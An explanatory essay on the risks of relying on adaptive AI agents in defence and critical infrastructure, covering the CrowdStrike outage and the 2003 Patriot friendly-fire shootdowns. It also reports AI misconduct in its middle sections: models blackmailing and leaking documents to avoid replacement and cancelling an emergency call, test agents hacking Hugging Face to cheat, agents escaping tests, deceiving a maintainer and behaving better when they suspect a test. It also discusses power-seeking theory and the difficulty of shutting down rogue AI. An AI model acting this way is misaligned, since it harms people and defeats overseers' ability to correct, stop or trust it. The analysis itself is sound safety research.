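# Security risks of depending on goal-driven, adaptive artificial agents in defence and critical services

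## What it means to depend on a goal-driven, adaptive machine

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step human direction. Armed forces, electricity grid operators, emergency services and research laboratories are giving such agents work that people used to do. The agent may do something its users did not want, and the users may be unable to notice a problem, stop the agent or replace it. Either can happen without the other. An agent can misbehave even if nobody relies on it, and a hospital can be in trouble when a machine it relies on goes down, even if that machine has no goals.

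### From thermostats to adaptive agents

A thermostat is a fixed automatic device. It turns on the boiler when the temperature falls below a set point, as its designer decided in advance. A pressure-operated landmine works the same way. Enough weight sets it off, whoever is standing there. Both act without supervision, but neither compares possible actions.

A goal-driven agent chooses actions by how well they serve a set aim, instead of following a fixed list of steps. When a driver enters a destination into a satnav, the program ranks the possible routes by arrival time and picks one that nobody at the company wrote down in advance. An air-defence program might likewise compare ways of assigning interceptors to incoming missiles and pick the one with the least expected damage. In both cases people supply the aim but not the means, so the satnav can pick a route that meets the stated aim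 but that the driver would have refused.

An adaptive agent changes its behaviour in response to experience or circumstances, so its designers have not fixed every response in advance. Some household thermostats now learn from residents' adjustments when to heat each room. A reconnaissance drone could similarly shift its search towards places where earlier flights found vehicles. A rough test of whether a machine is adaptive is to give it the same input a month later. An ordinary thermostat will respond as it did before, but a learning one may not, so an approval based on the earlier test may no longer be reliable.

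Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy, the power to act independently, from agency, which also includes how adaptably a system achieves its goals. In their account, agency is a matter of degree, and a system has more of it the more complex its environment and goals are, the more it does on its own, and the better it adapts. Agents built on hand-written rules have existed for decades. Language-model agents are more recent and use a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to plan a task and carry it out with software tools.

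Such an agent works in a loop. The model receives a request and proposes an action, such as running a piece of code or searching a database. A tool carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. The underlying model usually stays the same, but the plan changes, as do any notes the agent keeps from one task to the next. A mistake in those notes can last. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented fact that enters an agent's memory and influences its later reasoning.

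### Four questions about dependence

Dependence is the state in which a task would stop or get much worse if someone withdrew the machine, because no ready fallback exists. A fallback means the people, skills or other systems that can take over when a machine fails or its users withdraw it. Heavy use is not the same thing as dependence. A taxi firm whose drivers follow a satnav all day, but know the town, could lose it and carry on. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

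1. What stops if someone withdraws the machine?
2. How long does the fallback take to start?
3. Who still has the skill to do the work?
4. How many users share the same machine?

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a good case to test them on, because many organisations lost the same thing on the same night and several kept records.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike is a US cybersecurity firm whose Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than one per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

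CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the failure to a miscount. A new type of detection file had 21 fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20 values. Earlier files, and the files engineers used in testing, had a wildcard in the last field that matched anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July file required a real comparison in that field, which made the program read past the end of its list. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

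The CrowdStrike outage involved ordinary software, not an adaptive agent. Falcon does include machine-learning models, but the faulty file was configuration data, which CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) calls "separate and distinct" from them. The fault did not arise from learning or from pursuing a goal, so the outage is evidence about dependence but not about adaptive or goal-driven behaviour.

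The outage stopped much more than virus protection, because customers had installed Falcon on the machines that did their main work, and those machines failed. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that people in Phoenix and Portland could still call 911, but dispatchers had to handle the calls without their computer system. In Middletown, Ohio, the police warned that 911 calls were not arriving at all. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues probed hospital networks from the internet and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, they classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Probing from outside cannot show whether staff found a way around the problem, so these figures measure system failures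 rather than harm to patients.

CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file after 78 minutes, but recovery took longer and varied between services. Tully and colleagues found that 58% of the hospital services they timed were back within six hours and about 8% were out for more than two days. These are repair times, and a fallback can start well before the repair ends. Phoenix's fallback was pen and paper. New Hampshire's 911 service switched to backup systems, and its servers were fully working again by about 4 a.m., as the New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications (2024) announced that morning.

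Delta Air Lines had nothing comparable for matching crews to flights. In *Delta still hasn't totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage*, Koenig (2024) wrote that the airline's crew-tracking tool could not process the volume of changes. According to Fortune (2024), Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights and returned to normal four days after most other large carriers had nearly recovered. Its chief executive put the cost at half a billion dollars in five days, WGLT (2024) reported.

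Repairing the machines took different skills from working without them. Tully and colleagues write that the repair required direct access to each affected computer, but this was not quite true everywhere. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, most of the 8,647 crashes cleared with a restart once the corrected file was out, and 729 devices needed hands-on work. That work was simple (start the machine in safe mode, delete one file), but people with the right access had to walk from ward to ward to do it.

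People can lose the skill of working without machines if they don't practise it. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often underprepare for working without computers, and that medical errors become more likely when they have to. The loss can be quick. The legal blog Inside Privacy, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cites a study in which clinicians detected tumours during colonoscopy at a 6% lower rate after several months of working with AI assistance.

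Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024) reported on the day of the outage that CrowdStrike's website listed 41 US states as customers. Southwest and Alaska Airlines were not customers, and Koenig reports that they cancelled relatively few flights. The outage was what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once because they share a component, supplier or model. Fallbacks are especially vulnerable to such failures, because a spare computer running Falcon crashes along with the main one, and a neighbouring hospital that might have taken the patients may be down too. Customers could keep Falcon itself a version or two behind the latest release, but they could not do the same with the kind of file that failed. CrowdStrike has since begun to release those files in stages.

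### Why organisations come to depend on agents

Few organisations plan to become dependent on a machine. They adopt it because it is fast or cheap. Speed is much of the appeal of Maven, the US military's targeting system. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies for operators of facilities such as power stations and waterworks. It lists efficiency, better decisions and lower costs among the attractions of AI. Staff shortages also encourage automation. A control room that cannot fill its night shift has an obvious reason to automate it, and a few years later it has no night staff to call back.

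Competition adds to the pressure to depend on agents. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that once agents are faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may have to deploy them widely and cut back on human checking, or lose out to competitors who do. They reason from incentives rather than measurements. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect similar pressures to bring advanced AI into use in defence and sensitive parts of government. Human checking is a natural thing to cut because it is slow, adds salary costs and finds nothing on most days.

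### How the two risks feed each other

Dependence on a machine makes its unwanted actions worse mostly by letting them continue for longer. People who rely on a machine tend to accept its output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency, called automation bias, delays the discovery of faults. CISA warns that when an AI system directly adjusts physical equipment, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Switching an agent off can also be expensive. Delta's losses came to about $100 million a day, and a manager facing a bill of that size has a strong reason to leave a suspect agent running while someone investigates.

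When an agent's behaviour drifts, the staff's understanding of it goes out of date, and so do the manual procedures they wrote around it. If the agent has been wrong for weeks without anyone noticing, the records people need to take over may be wrong too. Bengio and colleagues consider a more alarming case, in which future agents gain people's trust or copy themselves to other servers to avoid human intervention. Staying in operation would then be an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps with many different final aims. They also point out that an agent doesn't need to scheme for power that people give it voluntarily. For most organisations, handing over power in this way is probably the more immediate concern.

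The CrowdStrike outage was in some ways easier to handle than a fault in an adaptive agent can be. The crashes were obvious, the supplier found the bad file within hours, and the fix was to delete it. An adaptive agent that goes wrong may keep running and producing plausible output, and there may be no single file to delete. CISA lists longer recovery times as one effect of AI systems whose decisions people cannot explain. It advises operators to keep a record of a known good state and to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control. This advice is sound as long as the older controls still work and someone on shift can run them.

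Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace a system whose actions they do not want. The term has no settled meaning. Stix and colleagues compared published definitions and found that only some require a machine more intelligent than humans, and only some treat the loss as close to irreversible. Experts also disagree about how likely it is. According to the account of the 2026 safety report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some call it implausible and others consider it likely enough to take seriously.

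Stix and colleagues suggest grading loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their mildest grade, "deviation", covers events that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps expensive to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, on the scale of human extinction. They count plain malfunctions among the possible triggers, so an agent could cause any of these without having acquired bad goals. Dependence mainly affects persistence. If an agent starts to misdirect power on a grid whose engineers can take over by hand in ten minutes, the result is probably a deviation. If nobody has run the grid by hand for years, the same error could go on long enough to become a bounded loss of control.

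## The 2015 warning in a US military journal

In April 2015, well before language-model agents existed, *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the US National Defense University, published an article linking dependence on machines to the risk of losing control of them. In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) write that defence, disaster response and scientific research all use technology for critical functions, and that some common tasks would be laborious or impossible without it. The technology is also becoming more capable. They conclude that people need to consider that goal-driven, adaptive agents could become adversaries instead of tools.

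Dependence on machines makes their unwanted actions more damaging but no more likely, so Eshelman and Derrick need a separate reason to expect such actions. They take it from Steve Omohundro, a researcher trained in physics and mathematics, who had argued since 2007 that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to resist being switched off. The soundness of their warning depends largely on whether he is right.

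### What the article argued

Eshelman and Derrick define a goal-driven agent as an autonomous agent or system that has a goal, sensors to take in information and effectors to act on its surroundings. They describe an autonomous agent as one that works without direct human guidance, and an autonomous system as one whose designer has not fixed its response to every condition. These definitions are broad enough to cover a robot vacuum cleaner. The article defines "adversarial" technology as technology that, without human control, works against human interests or interferes with people's use of technology, so a machine can be adversarial without any hostile intent.

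They make four assumptions about the future:

- Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, will hold in the near term.
- Quantum computing will keep advancing.
- Economic and military incentives, and plain convenience, will keep pushing the technology forward.
- More and more systems will connect to each other.

The argument needs only the assumptions about incentives and connection, which have held up well. Quantum computers have had little to do with the rise of AI agents. Some of the article has dated badly. It says that superintelligence, human-level AI "or even AI" did not exist in any measurable way, but it defines AI as computers doing tasks such as speech recognition and translation, which many readers' phones could already do.

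The article's most specific complaint is that US Cyber Command, which defends the Pentagon's networks, was fixated on human hackers and paid no explicit attention to artificial agents. Eshelman and Derrick gave examples of how far such agents had come, including the contests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was running for self-defending software and disaster robots. Derrick had also built an agent that interviewed people at border crossings and looked for signs of lying in their physiology and behaviour.

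The paper made two modest recommendations. The first was for the Department of Defense to set up a working group with industry to study American and allied work on AI and report to officials. The second was for research into how to express ethics in a form that machines could use. The paper expressed doubt that any country could hold back AI research alone, and acknowledged that machine intelligence might level off near where it was. Neither recommendation deals with dependence. Since the paper opened with tasks that people could hardly do without machines, it could have recommended that the Pentagon list those tasks and keep some people in practice at them.

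### The worms, Stuxnet and Heartbleed

Eshelman and Derrick write that three computer worms, I Love You (2000), Code Red (2001) and MyDoom (2004), and the Heartbleed bug (2014) "approach the concept" of adversarial technology. They add that Stuxnet (2010) might meet some of the requirements. All five caused serious trouble, but none involved an agent that compared possible actions and learned from the results.

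A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The I Love You worm arrived as an email attachment and, when someone opened it, damaged files and mailed itself to the people in the victim's address book. It did much the same on every machine. Code Red switched between spreading and attacking according to the day of the month. Such a program acts without supervision, as a landmine does, and its author cannot call it back. But it cannot look for another method when the one its author wrote stops working.

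Stuxnet comes closer. It sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, but only when it found the particular arrangement of industrial equipment it was made for. It showed the operators normal readings while it changed the speed of the centrifuges. Its makers had worked all of this out beforehand, but the false readings are still relevant to the risks of dependence, because operators who rely only on their screens cannot notice a fault that the screens conceal.

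Heartbleed was a mistake in code rather than a program. It was in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of the world's websites used. The library did not check the stated length of a certain kind of message, so outsiders could read parts of a server's memory. Like the CrowdStrike fault, Heartbleed is a good example of a common-cause weakness but not of an artificial adversary.

Eshelman and Derrick describe their examples as intentional and instigated by people, which is true of the worms and Stuxnet but not of Heartbleed. They reasonably conclude that software needs no emotion or political agenda to do great harm, because simple goals assigned by people were enough. The claim that a more capable program might take up harmful aims that nobody assigned is harder to support.

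### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's case for that claim begins with an ideally rational system, which gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility in economics, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals take energy, money or computing power, and that having more of these usually makes a better outcome possible. So almost any final goal gives the system a reason to gather resources. Omohundro calls such instrumental goals "drives" because they appear in so many kinds of systems.

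Eshelman and Derrick list four drives and illustrate each:

- Efficiency means using less to do the same work. An agent might shut down a power grid that it had little use for but that people relied on.
- Avoiding the loss of resources might lead an agent to lock and monitor the doors of the building that houses its servers.
- Acquiring resources can involve exploring, trading or stealing. An agent might manipulate a financial market to pay for satellite bandwidth.
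- Increasing utility means searching for new behaviour that serves the goal. An agent might run simulations to find the best strategy.

The power grid is the best of these examples. The agent harms people without hostility, because its goal gives no weight to a service they cannot do without.

The list of drives varies between papers. Omohundro (2007) named self-preservation and creativity where Eshelman and Derrick list avoiding losses and increasing utility. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, added that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, because a system rewritten to pursue a different goal would do worse by its current one. This drive may be the most awkward for the people in charge, because they would correct the system by rewriting it.

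In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro argues that even a chess robot will resist being turned off unless someone designs it very carefully, because it can't play chess while it is off.

Ordinary chess programs do not resist being unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a project at Utrecht University, attributes this to the search space, the set of possibilities that a program searches. A chess program searches through positions on a board. Its goal has no meaning outside them, and "unplugged" is not a position, so more computing power would only make it better at chess. This seems right for chess programs and satnavs, but it is much less reassuring about a language-model agent that can read email and run code, because such an agent can read and act on messages about its own replacement.

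### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

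In a simplified example, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. The agent's goal is unknown, so each of the four outcomes gets a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution (any number between 0 and 1, say). Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the most valuable. Three of the four are open only to an agent that stays on, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on gives access to *n* outcomes, the probability that it is best is *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 91% for ten outcomes.

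Shuffling the values gives the same answer. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value falls on an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues' proof works in roughly this way. They take a reward function, swap which states receive which rewards, and look at what an optimal agent would do under each version. If one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers, at least half of the versions favour the larger set.

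They also define "power" as roughly the average of the best results an agent could achieve from a given state, taken over many possible goals. In the toy case with values between 0 and 1, that average is 0.5 after shutdown. It is 0.75 for an agent that stays on, because the agent can pick the best of three random numbers, which is 0.75 on average.

### The objections of Gallow and Thorstad

In the toy case, staying on is an advantage only because it lets the agent choose among the three outcomes later. If a throw of the dice decided the outcome instead, staying on would be worth the average of the three, and that average is better than the shutdown outcome only half the time.

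The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow imagines agents with randomly selected desires and works out which choices rationality would favour. Such agents would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation or acquiring resources, both of which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed among the means that most agents would pursue. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of an existential catastrophe.

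The random draw is also questionable, because developers train their systems towards particular behaviour and can train them to accept shutdown. If an agent gave shutdown a fixed value of 0.9 whenever an authorised person asked for it, at least one of the three random alternatives would still beat it about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). That is well below 75%, but far too high for an agent that runs a substation. The 27% figure also holds only if training gave the agent the value its developers intended.

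In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad, another philosopher, sets out five challenges to the leading theorems. He has stressed the difference between finding some power useful and seeking enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. The toy agent prefers three options to one, but it would take much more to show that it would seize a power station to get a fourth. The theorem also describes optimal policies, which training does not generally produce.

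The arguments of Gallow and Thorstad do not rule out a weaker claim, that an agent whose goal gives no weight to being stopped will often achieve that goal better if nobody stops it. Someone therefore has to design the agent to accept being stopped and check that it does, though the claim does not predict that agents will rebel. Experiments are needed to show how real systems behave.

### Blackmail and leaks in Anthropic's tests

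Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one such set of experiments as *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. In many versions, the model's instructions also gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails then revealed that the company was changing direction, or that a newer model would replace this one that afternoon. They also revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair, though nobody told the model to use that information.

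Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another scenario, the models could pass confidential documents to a competitor. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that all 16 leaked at least sometimes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4% of trials and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the Gemini models leaked in 99% or 100%. Models leaked documents when their goal conflicted with the company's, even if nobody threatened to replace them. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, the leaks stopped.

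The researchers also tested a more severe scenario, which they called extremely contrived. The executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some trials. A real company could also make the imaginary company's mistake of routing an alarm that someone's life depended on through a single agent, with nobody checking what the agent did.

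These results fit Omohundro's predictions about self-protection, but they are weaker evidence than they seem from the percentages. The researchers designed the scenarios to leave few harmless options, and the affair resembles a plot device from a thriller. A model trained on a lot of fiction may have been continuing the story. The researchers knew of no such behaviour in real use. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Tests are less reliable if a model behaves better when it suspects that it is being tested.

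Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. This is real progress, although the scenarios had become well known.

Tests in more realistic settings have found lower rates of misconduct, but not zero. Scientific American reports on 122 runs in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models with access to the internet. The institute counted 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. That is about one run in twelve, which would still be a poor record for an agent with access to a hospital's network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Some agents contacted real people with malicious files, and some left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. In the most serious case, an agent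 kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards the maintainer of a software project, who rejected its code. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

### Whether the Hugging Face agents were "rogue"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Newspapers called the agents "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked specialists whether that word was right.

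Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, did not think the word applied. He said the system had done what OpenAI asked, and its way of doing it "was to cheat, basically". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant that the system had acted far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying that it had developed malicious goals of its own. He also denied that the system had merely followed orders, because breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

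Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree more about the word "rogue" than about the event. Woodward takes it to describe a motive, and Hobbhahn takes it to describe conduct. Conduct is what matters to people who rely on an agent, because an agent that will break into a stranger's computers to finish its work is unsafe to rely on, however closely it keeps to its task. The agents also acquired something they had no right to because it helped with a goal that people had set, which is close to what Omohundro predicted.

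In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* still described loss of control as "hypothetical". The Hugging Face incident was not a case of it in the stronger senses, because OpenAI could still switch its agents off. *On the Loose*, an essay in Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, likewise describes the agents as rogue but not "sovereign". They never copied their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other machines or tried to obtain replacement computers, so someone could have stopped them by unplugging the hardware.

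### "Sovereign Agents" and its critics

*Sovereign Agents*, a November 2026 report by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, examines agents that cannot simply be switched off. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it. CNAS's earlier report *Technology Roulette* (2018) warned armed forces that technological superiority is not the same as security, and that complex, opaque systems were likely to cause accidents.

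*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI program, summarises the new report by Hayum and colleagues. The report separates "persistent" agents, which run outside human control but pursue a fixed goal with an end, from "sovereign" agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. An agent is minimally sovereign if it can keep itself hosted on some computer and revise its own aims. Five further abilities make it more formidable: acquiring resources, multiplying, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. Several of these are Omohundro's drives, now treated as testable abilities.

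Hayum and colleagues think such agents will be possible soon, if they are not already. They cite, as warning shots, disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that agents had escaped from cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 and attacked real systems. Under their classification, these agents were persistent but not sovereign. They want AI companies to test for sovereignty. They also want a duty to report incidents, and legal liability for anyone who releases a sovereign agent. They propose a joint body of government and industry like the Conficker Working Group, which fought the Conficker worm in 2009. The response to that worm may be a useful precedent for organising a defence against software that nobody can recall.

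Hermes objects that the report's framing of the threat goes beyond the evidence, because the failures of that summer were small and mundane. When Stokel-Walker wrote, the damage Hugging Face had disclosed was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues treat agents that can pay for and extend their own operation as an emerging prospect that still faces technical barriers. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, observes that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. Much of the evidence for escapes comes from the companies that ran the tests, and outside researchers have had to ask OpenAI for more detail.

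Ball disagrees with the remedy, because he thinks sovereign agents are inevitable and doubts that prohibition would help. Large models cost money to run, so an agent on its own would have to earn that money, and a complete ban would remove the legal ways to do so and push it towards crime. Ball would rather give every agent a permanent identifier, so that authorities could freeze the assets of those that break the law. Running costs do limit how far such agents could multiply, but the identifier scheme is speculative, and Ball concedes that nobody is close to building it.

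Cutting an agent's power can be difficult even when the agent stays in one place. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined what would happen if the United States tried to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They found that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Officials might not know where the system was running, and they would realistically have to go through the courts to get an order. On-site backup power could also keep the system running after a grid cut, as it kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Data centres have this backup because their customers cannot tolerate an interruption. A cut that stopped the agent would also interrupt service to those customers, some of which may be hospitals or emergency services.

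## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Soldiers could switch off the US Army's Patriot air-defence system at any moment during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it was hard to notice within a minute or less that the system was wrong. In under two weeks, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a third aircraft attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

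### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at screens. When the radar picks up an object, the software follows it as a "track" and classifies it, largely by how it flies. The battery also sends a coded radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The screen then shows a symbol for the object's classification, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signal).

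In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience with such systems, much of it as a US Army psychologist. He explains that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. They have a few minutes at most, and sometimes only seconds, to deal with a ballistic missile.

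Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among returning bombers and other friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraq's Scud missiles.

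Patriot's software compared each track with criteria that engineers had written beforehand, and it did not learn. The shootdowns are therefore evidence about how people rely on an automatic weapon, not about how an adaptive one behaves. An adaptive classifier might have learned to dismiss Patriot's false alarms, or it might have developed new errors after the Army finished testing it.

### The Tornado

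In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they followed the rules for self-defence.

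The board found many contributing faults. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, most likely because it lost power, and the cockpit did not display the power loss. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

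The airmen did not know that their IFF was dead, and the soldiers did not know that a friendly aircraft was returning to base. The Army had trained the soldiers to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the soldiers had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

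### The F-16

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Washington Post, as quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003), reported that the battery had apparently prepared to fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the radar and launcher on automatic, which would mean nobody was at the screen to correct a mistake.

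Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the F-16 pilot had to interpret an electronic warning in very little time. Pilots were already wary of Patriot. The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, reported that some had to take evasive action and radio for help to make a Patriot battery break its radar lock.

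### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired. Hawley writes that they had units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had been with the battalion, describes a symbol with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on one of the batteries. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre reported the missile, and each report made the other two more confident.

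There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The batteries shared a design and its faults, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. This common-cause failure was less obvious than the CrowdStrike crash because every screen kept working.

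The officer directing the battle gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". In Hawley's account, he only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. Riggs reports that two missiles launched before the crew could check whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Hawley believes that an interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft while searching for the nonexistent missile.

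According to The Washington Post, the official summary says only that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details. Riggs found that the battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody can reconstruct the sequence of events with confidence.

Riggs had watched the false tracks appear in Kuwait before the invasion. According to an internal Army report, a battery in Jordan had seen them too, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. On the night White died, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw his companion's F/A-18 turn into a missile symbol. Its officers had more time and examined the flight data despite an order to launch, then held fire. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot White down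 showed fifteen missiles at once. Its officers had authority to fire but no longer trusted the screen, and also held fire. Riggs relies on unnamed Army sources for these events. If the sources are right, human judgement was a useful safeguard when crews had time to check or a reason to doubt the screen.

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were in.

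In the 2003 war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would still have raised 41 false alarms, and about four in five of the tracks it labelled as missiles would have been friendly aircraft. Even a very accurate classifier can be a poor guide to when to shoot if nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

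The panel recommended giving operators more control. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would have had little time to overrule the machine and little information to go on. He puts more blame on how the Army and its contractor Raytheon developed the software, because users tested it too late to change the basic design. Operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. The case of the second southern battery suggests that Ding is a little too pessimistic about crews, though that battery had the extra time he says the others lacked.

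In 1992, Hawley warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. He thinks the Army then trusted the system naively while reducing its crews' experience and training. The law required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience this could mean little more than having someone at the controls. In his view, a badly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. The shooting down of the Tornado is a good example, because soldiers made the decision to fire, but they relied on the system's identification of the target.

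### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

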